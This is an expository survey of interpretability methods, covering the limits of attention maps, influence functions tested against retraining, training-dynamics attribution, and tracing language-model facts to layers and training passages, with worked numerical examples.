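The earlier finding that extra attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation brought no overall benefit is a narrow one. Dangal and Shakya added the same bonus in every head and layer, so gains from some heads may have been offset by losses from others. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although they measured predictions at distances of up to 90. In the OPT model, their measure improved by 2.8 percentage points at a distance of 15 tokens and worsened by 1.5 points at 40. If those effects are real, the weights did influence the output, but not in the direction the experiment was designed to produce.

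Dangal and Shakya also tested whether attention to distant tokens predicts recall. They gave models four invented facts, each with a made-up name, and checked whether the correct name ranked above the other three, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and a LLaMA model of similar size in 58.5%. In OPT, average attention at that distance was 82% lower than at five tokens, and in LLaMA it was 90% lower. The model whose attention fell less therefore recalled more, as expected if the two were linked, although Dangal and Shakya present this comparison as evidence against a link. Their better evidence is that both models' recall improved with distance while attention fell, but the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

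Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) describe a failed attempt to find semantic relations in attention maps in *LLMs Explain't*. To study how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog, they first looked for attention heads that linked such pairs of words. They then shuffled the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer), swapped positions, and added noise to the scores from which heads compute their weights. The resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. As with the saliency maps that looked much the same after randomisation, a reader could have found a plausible interpretation of a map that no longer had a sound basis.

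They report no figures for this part of the study, so it isn't clear how similar the maps were or who judged them. They also argue that tokens lose their identity, because by the middle layers the hidden states had become much less similar to the original embeddings. Brunner and colleagues also found that hidden states moved away from the input embeddings, but a linear map could still recover nearly all the words. Their results suggest the weaker conclusion that a hidden state can look very different from its original word and still identify it.

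### Routes and contents

Attention maps are most reliable for questions about a single layer. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution methods, gives the example of asking whether a head attends to the previous token. Eggen and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found heads that attend at a fixed offset like this, and others that follow particular grammatical relations. In one language model, attention in the early layers depended mainly on position, attention in the middle layers matched grammatical structure most closely, and attention in deeper layers spanned longer distances.

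Such patterns can reveal a real change with depth. In one example from the translation model that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, the model has written "a" and is about to write "student". Heads in the earlier layers gave most weight to "ein", the German for "a", while heads in the later layers gave most weight to "Schüler", the German for "student". The map shows that the model drew on different positions at different depths, which would be hard to learn from its output alone.

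An attention weight of zero is more informative than a large one because it rules out any direct transfer from that position through that head, although the information may still arrive indirectly if another token picked it up in an earlier layer. A large weight shows only that information could pass. If "is" attends strongly to "France", the weight doesn't show whether the value vector carried the country's name, its continent or its capital. Researchers can test whether the answer "Paris" depends on that connection by blocking it and checking whether the answer changes. To find out what information passed through it, they have to examine the hidden states.

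## Influence functions checked against retraining

Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a network's output, and researchers can check an estimate by removing the example and training again. The estimates match the retraining results well for simple models but often poorly for deep networks. Newer methods track an example's influence over the course of training, which brings them closer to showing when a network learned something.

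### From a gradient to a predicted change

Training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise $R(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ examples. Call the resulting weights $\hat\theta$. If one example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead, where $L$ is the loss on one example. The gradient of this sum must be zero at the new minimum. If the weights have moved by a small amount $\Delta$, the gradient of $R$ has changed from zero to about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Therefore

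$$H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that example, per unit of extra weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied this formula to neural networks. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training example's gradient is its pull on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the training loss curves less. The test gradient converts the weight change into a change in the test loss. A negative influence means that giving $z$ more weight in training would lower the test loss, so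 $z$ is helpful. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

The smallest possible model has one weight and predicts the same number every time. With the loss $\frac12(x-\theta)^2$, the best prediction is the mean, which is 4 for the data 1, 2, 3, 4, 10. Removing 10 leaves a mean of 2.5, a change of −1.5. To get the influence estimate, note that the gradient for 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$ and the Hessian is 1, so

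$$\Delta \approx \tfrac15 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.2$$

The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing 10 leaves four numbers, so the true change is −6/4. For a dataset of 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be too small by 0.1%.

The test gradient can add a second error because the formula extends the loss in a straight line, while the real loss curves. If the test number is 3, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 when the mean moves from 4 to 2.5. The formula uses the slope at 4 and predicts a fall of 1.2, which would make the loss negative.

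In a neural network, the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to write out and invert. Koh and Liang approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient through a series of faster calculations, then reuse that product for every training example. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, but neither is usually true of a neural network. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it has a usable inverse.

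### Where the estimates matched

Koh and Liang first tested influence functions on a linear classifier of MNIST digits with 7,840 weights. For one misclassified test digit, they retrained the classifier without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The changes in test loss closely matched the influence functions' predictions. They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not fully converged. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

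They also used the method to explain errors in a linear model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had deliberately removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was not obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

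The training examples that most influence a prediction do not always look relevant to it. Koh and Liang retrained the last layer of an Inception network to separate dogs from fish, and some of the images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were photographs of dogs. A list of only similar fish would have been less accurate, even though it would have seemed more plausible.

### Where they failed

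Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks. They began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. In a network with one hidden layer, the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units per layer to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably. Because the Hessian was exact, these failures can't come from approximating its inverse, although the networks trained without weight decay did need some damping.

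The experiment on image classifiers used the test image with the highest loss. Each of the 40 training images with the most influence on it was removed, and training then continued briefly from the existing weights. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
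| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG-13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG-14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The correlations fall with depth, but the networks also differ in size and design, and each figure comes from a single test image. Correlations can vary widely between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 for a small convolutional network like Koh and Liang's. The correlation also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues evaluated training images with low estimated influence instead of the most influential ones. Weight decay doesn't always help either, since VGG-13 had a higher correlation on CIFAR-10 without it, at 0.73.

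On ImageNet, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining was an unreliable standard here, because training for two more passes through the data, with no image removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Removing one image in 1.2 million could easily have a smaller effect than those extra passes.

Basu and colleagues say the failures occur partly because the loss curves more sharply in deeper networks, which makes the straight-line approximation less accurate. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and considered the reason for the fragility still unclear.

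### A response close to the trained weights

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Juhan Bae and co-authors divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five sources. Two are calculation errors, which come from the linear approximation and the approximate inverse of the Hessian. The other three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. It starts from the trained weights, whereas retraining from scratch may lead to different weights. Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones. And if training stopped early, further training would move the weights even with no example removed.

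They found that these differences between the questions accounted for most of the gap. The estimates were often close to what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes the weights that result from raising the loss on the removed example while keeping the network's weights, and its outputs on the training data, close to their original values.

The example of the mean shows how this divides the error. With damping of 0.2, this local response minimises

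$$\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2 - \tfrac15\cdot\tfrac12(10-\theta)^2 + \tfrac{0.2}{2}(\theta-4)^2$$

The first term keeps the prediction near 4, the second pushes it away from 10, and the third is the damping. The minimum is at 2.8, a change of −1.2. The influence estimate with the same damping is $-1.2/1.2 = -1.0$, while real removal gives −1.5. Of this 0.5 gap, 0.3 comes from adding damping to the objective, and 0.2 is the estimate's error in approximating the damped minimum.

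This interpretation makes the failures less damaging, because a local response can still help find mislabelled or unusually influential examples. But a local response doesn't support the claim that a network would have lacked some piece of knowledge if it had never seen a particular sentence. It is less clear how much the starting point matters, because Basu and colleagues found similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or from the existing weights.

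### Removing every example of one kind

Removing a single training example may have little effect if many others contain the same information. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed whole categories of examples. They trained small GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained matching models without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or supported a chosen fact. For test sentences that only the model trained on the full data handled correctly, they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences belonged to the removed category.

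For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best of three influence methods reached 86%. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30%, although a keyword search found the right kind of sentence every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still related to the test sentence. For example, a sentence containing "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn the reflexive.

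This is a more useful check on what a model learned from, but in some respects an easier one. The rankings used the difference between an example's influence on the correct sentence and its influence on an incorrect counterpart, so the user had to know the right answer in advance. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained only once for each condition, and they note that retraining results are sensitive to chance.

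### Influence as a covariance of losses

The influence formula gives one fixed value for each pair of examples. It starts from a loss that is a sum, which is the same in any order, so the value doesn't depend on when the network saw each example. But an example's effect may depend on what the network has already learned. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whatever helps a model learn "dog" early in training may later harm its ability to tell a poodle from a terrier.

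One could recompute the formula at every checkpoint, but an unfinished network is usually far from a minimum, where the formula has least justification. Lee and colleagues use a Bayesian version instead. It replaces the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over possible weights $w$. Apart from a prior, the distribution is

$$p(w) \propto e^{-\sum_i \beta_i \ell_i(w)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\beta_i$ is that example's importance, normally 1. Weights with a low training loss are more probable. Differentiating the average loss on example $j$ with respect to $\beta_i$ gives

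$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\ell_j]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

If weights that have a low loss on "dog" also tend to have a low loss on "cat", the two losses have a positive covariance. Giving "dog" more importance then lowers the loss on "cat", so its influence is negative, which as before means it is helpful.

For the data 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and a flat prior, the distribution of $\theta$ is a bell curve centred on 4 with variance 1/5. The covariance between the loss on 10 and $\theta$ is −1.2, so reducing the importance of 10 from 1 to 0 should change the mean by −1.2. This calculation gives the same result as the classical estimate without using an inverse Hessian.

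Nobody can calculate the distribution exactly for a real network. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes how to sample from it near a checkpoint. The procedure starts at the checkpoint's weights and takes training steps with added random noise, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards the start. It records the losses after each step and computes their covariance. The results can depend on the step size and the strength of the penalty.

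Lee and colleagues also predict when influence should change. Suppose the network is moving between two kinds of solution, $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance is then the average covariance within each solution plus

$$\pi_U \pi_V\, (\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ under solution $U$. If moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the loss on one example by 2 and on another by 1, this term is 0.5 when the solutions are equally probable, but only about 0.1 when one of them has a probability of 95%. Influence may therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions differ most.

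### A small network learning about animals

To test these predictions, Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to produce a list of 15 features for each of eight items, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network learned to distinguish animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally individual animals such as dogs and cats.

In this kind of network, each distinction has a strength $g(t)$ that follows a known curve over training time $t$:

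$$g(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/g(0)}$$

Here $s$ is how strongly the distinction appears in the data, and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The learned strength stays near its small starting value, then climbs quickly and levels off at $s$. It climbs sooner when $s$ is larger.

The influence of "dog" on "sparrow" changed sign during training. Giving "dog" more weight helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt once it was learning to separate mammals from birds. In each stage, the influence peaked when the network's hidden states for the two groups moved apart.

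Lee and colleagues checked this by training the network again without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training. The pattern resembled the Bayesian estimates and a separate mathematical derivation. However, the Bayesian estimates they displayed used the settings that correlated best with retraining, so the match shows that the method can reproduce the right pattern, but not that an analyst would find suitable settings without retraining. A damped version of the classical formula, recomputed over training, also showed influence changing with time.

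They then removed "dog" for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt the network's performance on "cat" the most. Removing it around epoch 6,000, near the peak of its harmful influence, improved it the most. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier, as expected if the network separates birds from mammals before it separates cats from dogs.

### Repeated patterns and brackets in a language model

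Lee and colleagues also studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They grouped tokens by their role in a text and averaged the influence between groups. One group contained tokens that complete a pattern from earlier in the text, such as the second B in "A B … A B". Transformers learn to predict these tokens with induction heads, which are attention heads that look back at the token that followed the previous A.

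The influence among these tokens began to strengthen after about 128 training steps, peaked around step 30,000, and then declined. This agrees with earlier findings on when Pythia models form the mechanisms for such predictions. Very early in training, opening and closing brackets each helped the model learn the other, but their influence on each other soon became negative as the model learned to distinguish them.

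The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the early changes clearly, so the researchers trained another copy and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, while influence involving the unrepeated halves did not. The induction heads had begun to form slightly before this rise.

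In a further experiment, the researchers gave repeated patterns extra weight during limited periods of training. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the heads were starting to form than it did earlier. This is better evidence than the matching curves alone, because they changed the training and measured the result. But the experiment tested a general skill in a very small model, and that skill had far more training examples than any single fact would have.

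### Dividing an output among training steps

Some methods sum an example's influence over many checkpoints. If the example helps early in training and harms later, the two effects may cancel in the total. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contributions separate by dividing an output among training examples, individual weights and training steps.

The calculation resembles integrated gradients, but it follows a path through the network's weights instead of its inputs. For training step $s$, it averages the output's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones and multiplies this by the change in the weights. Adding the results for all $N$ steps gives the trained network's output:

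$$f_{\theta_N}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} \Big(\int_0^1 \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_s + t(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)}(x)\,dt\Big) \cdot (\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s)$$

Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and outputs $w^2$, and training moves $w$ from 0 to 1 and then to 3. The average gradient is 1 during the first step and 4 during the second, so the steps contribute $1 \times 1 = 1$ and $4 \times 2 = 8$ to the final output of 9. If one training example caused three quarters of the second movement, its score for that step is three quarters of 8, or 6. Eichin and colleagues calculate each example's share for AdamW, a common training algorithm that combines current and past gradients, and give weight decay a separate score.

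On three small networks, the sum reproduced every classification once Eichin and colleagues used 100 points to approximate each integral. Even an exact sum only divides up credit. Without the example in the illustration, training would have taken a different course from the second step onward, and every later contribution could have changed. Eichin and colleagues state that the method isn't designed to provide causal explanations. All the methods they compared did poorly in a test of how well the scores predict the effect of changing the training data. Theirs did about as well as TracIn, a simpler gradient method, and slightly worse than another called TRAK.

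Eichin and colleagues applied the method to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It had almost memorised the training data by step 800, but reached 100% accuracy on new sums only at step 1,939. By these scores, the output layer contributed most during memorisation. The middle layers became more important just before a second peak in the output layer's influence, and the input embeddings gained influence later. The researchers interpret this as the outer layers adjusting to a procedure that the middle layers had already learned.

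To test that interpretation, the researchers copied the trained attention layer and the first layer of the feed-forward network into a new transformer and left the rest random. The new transformer learned to solve new sums within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. The copied layers therefore contained something that made learning to generalise much faster. This test is stronger evidence for the interpretation than the scores are, because a different explanation of the training could have failed it.

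For EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual language model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the researchers had 37 checkpoints but not a record of every training step. They therefore simulated one update at each checkpoint, using a newly sampled batch of text, and divided the resulting change in loss among the model's weights. Up to about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from feed-forward networks, first in layers near the input and then in layers near the output. After that, attention and the lower and middle layers became relatively more important.

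The scores added up almost perfectly to the simulated changes in loss, but this doesn't show that the simulated updates represent the thousands of real ones between checkpoints. Eichin and colleagues suggest that EuroLLM first built representations and later learned to combine information from context. They had tested the smaller transformer by changing it, but they made no such change to EuroLLM to test this suggestion.

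### What it takes to date learning

A peak in Bayesian influence shows when a model would have been most sensitive to an example. It doesn't show that the model learned from the example then, and the model may not have seen it yet. Lee and colleagues point out that in that case the estimate can still be read as the effect of introducing the example for the first time. ExPLAIND's scores, when calculated for every step, do describe updates that took place. But an update can contribute to the probability of "Paris" long before the model gives that answer, or after it already does so reliably.

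Removing examples for a limited period provides more direct evidence, but the result depends on what researchers measure afterwards. In the experiment with "dog", they recorded the loss on "cat" only during the 100 epochs of the removal, and the network may have caught up once "dog" returned. To find out whether a language model needed a given period of training to learn the capital of France, researchers would have to remove the relevant sentences during that period, finish training, and test the final model. Even then, a correct answer would not show that the model had learned nothing from those sentences in the original run, since later sentences could have taught it the same fact.

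## Tracing a language model's facts to layers and training sentences

A language model's training examples are passages of text, so influence functions might identify the sentences from which the model learned that Paris is the capital of France. One version of the method also divides each passage's score among the model's layers. The scores are distributed across layers differently for recited facts than for reasoning, but this division assumes that layers can be treated separately. The highest-scoring passages often don't state the fact.

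### An approximation that separates the layers

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. The largest networks previously studied this way had 300 million. The researchers scored each passage by how much adding it to the training data would raise the log-probability of a chosen completion, such as "hydrogen and oxygen" after "Water is composed of". Helpful passages therefore have positive scores here, although their influence on a loss would be negative.

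Grosse and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear functions of its weights near their trained values. $G$ is as large as the Hessian, so they approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC first treats layers as independent. It keeps one block of $G$ for each layer and sets to zero every entry that links weights in different layers. But a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block alone still has 16 trillion entries.

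To shrink a block, EK-FAC uses the fact that the gradient for the weight connecting input $i$ to output $j$ is a product $a_i g_j$, where $a_i$ is the input and $g_j$ is the gradient at the output. The block contains averages of products of two such gradients. If the inputs and the output gradients varied independently, each average would split into one factor for the inputs and one for the output gradients:

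$$G_\ell \approx A_\ell \otimes S_\ell$$

Here $A_\ell$ holds the average products of the layer's inputs, $S_\ell$ holds the average products of its output gradients, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. In the example, $A_\ell$ has 1 million entries and $S_\ell$ has 16 million, and a computer can invert each separately. This approximation is the older K-FAC method. The eigenvalue correction keeps the main directions that $A_\ell$ and $S_\ell$ define, but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients instead of assuming that the inputs and output gradients are independent.

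Because the approximate matrix has no entries linking different layers, the influence of a training passage $z$ becomes a sum with one term per layer:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} q_\ell^\top \big(\hat{G}_\ell + \lambda I\big)^{-1} r_\ell$$

where $\hat{G}_\ell$ is the approximate block, $\lambda$ is the damping, $q_\ell$ is the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to the weights of layer $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ is the same gradient for the training passage. A layer gets a high score when the passage and the completion pull its weights in similar directions, after the correction for curvature.

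This makes the curvature calculation fast, but finding the most influential text still requires a gradient for every candidate passage. Computing gradients for the whole training set would take as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens for most experiments and processed many completions at once to share the computation among them. Sometimes they first selected 10,000 passages that shared words with the query, which is faster but excludes text related only in meaning.

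They checked the scores against the local response that influence functions approximate, because retraining would have taken too much computation and measures something different. On small networks and the 810-million-weight model, EK-FAC matched this response better than a plain product of gradients did, and about as well as an established iterative method that took much longer.

### Quotations at the top, reasoning in the middle

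Grosse and colleagues took the 500 most influential training passages for each of 50 queries and divided the layers of the 52-billion-weight model into nine groups. Averaged over the queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the groups.

The pattern was clearer for individual queries. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers, nearest the output, for memorised quotations, such as Tolstoy's opening sentence about happy families, and for simple facts, such as the composition of water. It was concentrated in the middle layers for arithmetic word problems, computer code and translation into Mandarin. Influence was also mainly in the middle layers for queries in which the model played the part of a dangerous AI, with some in the lower and upper layers. The smallest model showed roughly the same pattern, but less consistently.

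Grosse and colleagues also ranked passages using one third of the layers at a time. One query was "Inflation is often measured using", with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". The top passage named the index when they used only the upper or lower third of the layers. When they used only the middle third, the top passage discussed trade deficits, personal income and consumer confidence without naming the index. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are responsible for the most abstract generalisation.

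They add that this agrees with earlier research placing a language model's knowledge in its middle layers. The agreement is only partial, because their scores for simple facts were concentrated in the upper layers. These scores may reflect where two texts require similar changes to the model, which need not be where the model retrieves the answer. The upper layers help turn a hidden state into a next word, so two texts that both continue with "oxygen" could require similar changes there even if a middle layer had already retrieved the information.

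### How much the pattern owes to the approximation

A model with two layers and one weight in each shows what can go wrong when the links between layers are set to zero. Suppose the curvature matrix, the training passage's gradient and the completion's gradient are

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

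Treating the layers separately replaces both values of 0.5 with zero. The influence is then $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 3$, and a third of it comes from the second layer. With the full matrix, $G^{-1}r = (2, 0)$, so the influence is 2 and all of it comes from the first layer. The second weight doesn't need to move, because moving the first by 2 already produces the second entry of $r$ ($0.5 \times 2 = 1$).

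Nobody can write out a real model's full matrix to measure these errors. The accuracy check doesn't measure them either, because it compared only total scores. Those totals could rank passages well even if the approximation consistently moved credit from one layer to another. The contrast between quotations and reasoning is somewhat more reliable than any single layer's share, because an error that affected all queries equally couldn't produce it. But the links between layers may matter more for some kinds of query than for others.

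Grosse and colleagues also calculated influence using only the weights of the feed-forward networks, and held the attention parameters fixed. They chose the feed-forward networks because these contain most of a transformer's weights and because earlier research had located factual knowledge there. Since they relied on that earlier research, their results can't serve as independent evidence that feed-forward networks store facts. Leaving out the attention parameters could also affect the comparison between layers if attention matters more at some depths.

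Another limit is that $G$ treats the outputs as linear functions of the weights, so it can't describe learning that requires several weight matrices to change together. Grosse and colleagues give induction heads as an example. Learning a fact might also require such coordinated changes, if one layer has to represent "France" in a form that a later layer can turn into "Paris". The scores would then miss part of what happened in both layers.

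The layer pattern is therefore better evidence of where additional training text would affect an answer than of where the model stores that answer. Changing hidden states or switching off layers tests storage and use more directly.

### A president of an invented republic

Unexpectedly, the most influential passages for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly all mentioned the first president before giving the name. Grosse and colleagues tested whether order mattered by writing passages about things that don't exist, so that the model couldn't already have learned the answers. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", completed by "Zorald Pfaff". Another described gleem, a substance composed of hydrogenium and oxium.

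None of these passages had been in the training data, so their scores estimate the effect of adding them. Rewording a passage made little difference as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Removing the name reduced the influence almost to zero. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", also reduced it greatly. The influence that remained did not change when the researchers deleted the words about the presidency, so it came from the name alone.

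Translation gave a similar result. The passages that most helped the model translate English into Mandarin usually put the English first. In one passage, reversing the order of the sentences lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a transformer handles words in its input differently from words it is about to predict. It processes "Republic of Astrobia" in a prompt from the lower layers upwards, but it forms a detailed prediction of "Zorald Pfaff" in the upper layers. When the name comes first in a training sentence, the model learns to predict the republic from the name, so training on that sentence changes the wrong layers for answering the original question.

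The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured influence scores, not what a model learns from the sentences. A method that ignores links between layers may miss a change in the lower layers that helps the upper ones. Grosse and colleagues warn that models could learn to generalise across word orders through processes that influence functions don't capture. Training a model on each version of the sentence and asking it who was president would avoid that problem.

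### Many passages with small effects

An influence of 1 means that adding a passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. For eight queries to the 52-billion-weight model, Grosse and colleagues found no passage with an influence that high, and few above 0.1. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. They infer that the model learned these completions from many passages together.

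The content of the influential passages varied with the model's size. For an arithmetic problem about selling hair clips, the smallest model's influential passages included one about a legal dispute over the clips on an elevator cable, while the largest model's included solutions to other math problems. The difference was smaller for simple facts, where even the smallest model's top 100 passages often contained the information needed to answer.

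Grosse and colleagues generally left out passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They say such passages might reflect either an error in the algorithm or a real pattern of influence. Filtering them out makes the lists easier to read but also makes the method look more plausible than the unfiltered results would. To count how often influential text states a fact, researchers need a fixed rule for what counts as stating it, and later studies provide one.

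### Influence compared with keyword search

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) compared methods for finding the training examples that express a given fact. Some methods compared gradients and others compared hidden representations. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Although BM25 doesn't use the model, it beat all the other methods on facts taken from Wikipedia, even after the researchers tuned which layers and checkpoints those methods used. The gap was much smaller on artificial facts, especially when the training examples expressed the same fact in different words.

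*FASTTRACK* (2024) found that BM25, which matches words, did much worse after paraphrasing and could retrieve a sentence contradicting the fact. TracIn, the gradient method the paper examined, had a similar fault. It tended to retrieve examples in which the model had to fill in the same missing word, probably because these produce similar gradients.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, carried out a much larger comparison. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and developed an influence method called TrackStar that could search all of them. Its score for a training passage $z$ and a query $q$ is

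$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = \frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

($G$ is now a processed gradient, not a Hessian.) Read from right to left, the formula first divides each part of the gradient by its typical size, $\sqrt{V}$, so that a few large parts don't dominate. The random matrix $P$ then compresses the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536. The matrix $R$ stands in for the Hessian. Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of anything common to all of them, such as the wording "is located in the following country". Finally, the score is divided by the lengths of both processed gradients, so a long passage can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

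Even compressed, the gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes. But compression lets the researchers compute each passage's gradient once and reuse it for every query.

They tested the method on 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. For each fact, they checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated it. They also measured how much one further training step on a retrieved passage changed the probability of the right answer, and called the average over the ten passages the tail-patch score. They searched both C4 and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The table includes Gecko, which compares texts by meaning using a separate language model.

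| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia: fact in top ten | Wikipedia: change in answer's probability | C4: fact in top ten | C4: change in answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |

TrackStar was much better than the search methods at finding text that changes the model's answer, but much worse at finding text that states the fact. Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%. Chang and colleagues therefore distinguish attribution (finding text that supports a fact) from influence (finding text that affects the model).

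The distinction is sound, but the second measure favours TrackStar because the effect of one small training step depends mainly on the product of the two gradients, adjusted by the training algorithm, and TrackStar's score is a processed version of that product. The test also starts from the finished model, so it measures the effect of training on a passage once more rather than the passage's original effect. If the model learned a common fact early in training, another statement of that fact may change little, even if earlier statements were essential.

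The size of the search also mattered. TRAK, an earlier influence method, did reasonably well in tests where it chose among about 300 sentences per fact. When Chang and colleagues ran it on all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, a correct sentence appeared in its top ten for only 0.1% of facts, and the sentences it chose slightly lowered the probability of the right answer.

### What the influential passages contained

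For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. About another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Across all the facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer.

Some of the partial matches suggest how a model could guess an answer. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia. For the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other top passages had no apparent connection to the fact. The one for Cadillac's origin in Detroit was an announcement for a podcast about games and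 comics.

As models became larger and trained for longer, the passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the relevant fact more often. This may be because better models rely more on direct statements, as Chang and colleagues suggest, or because TrackStar's scores work better on those models.

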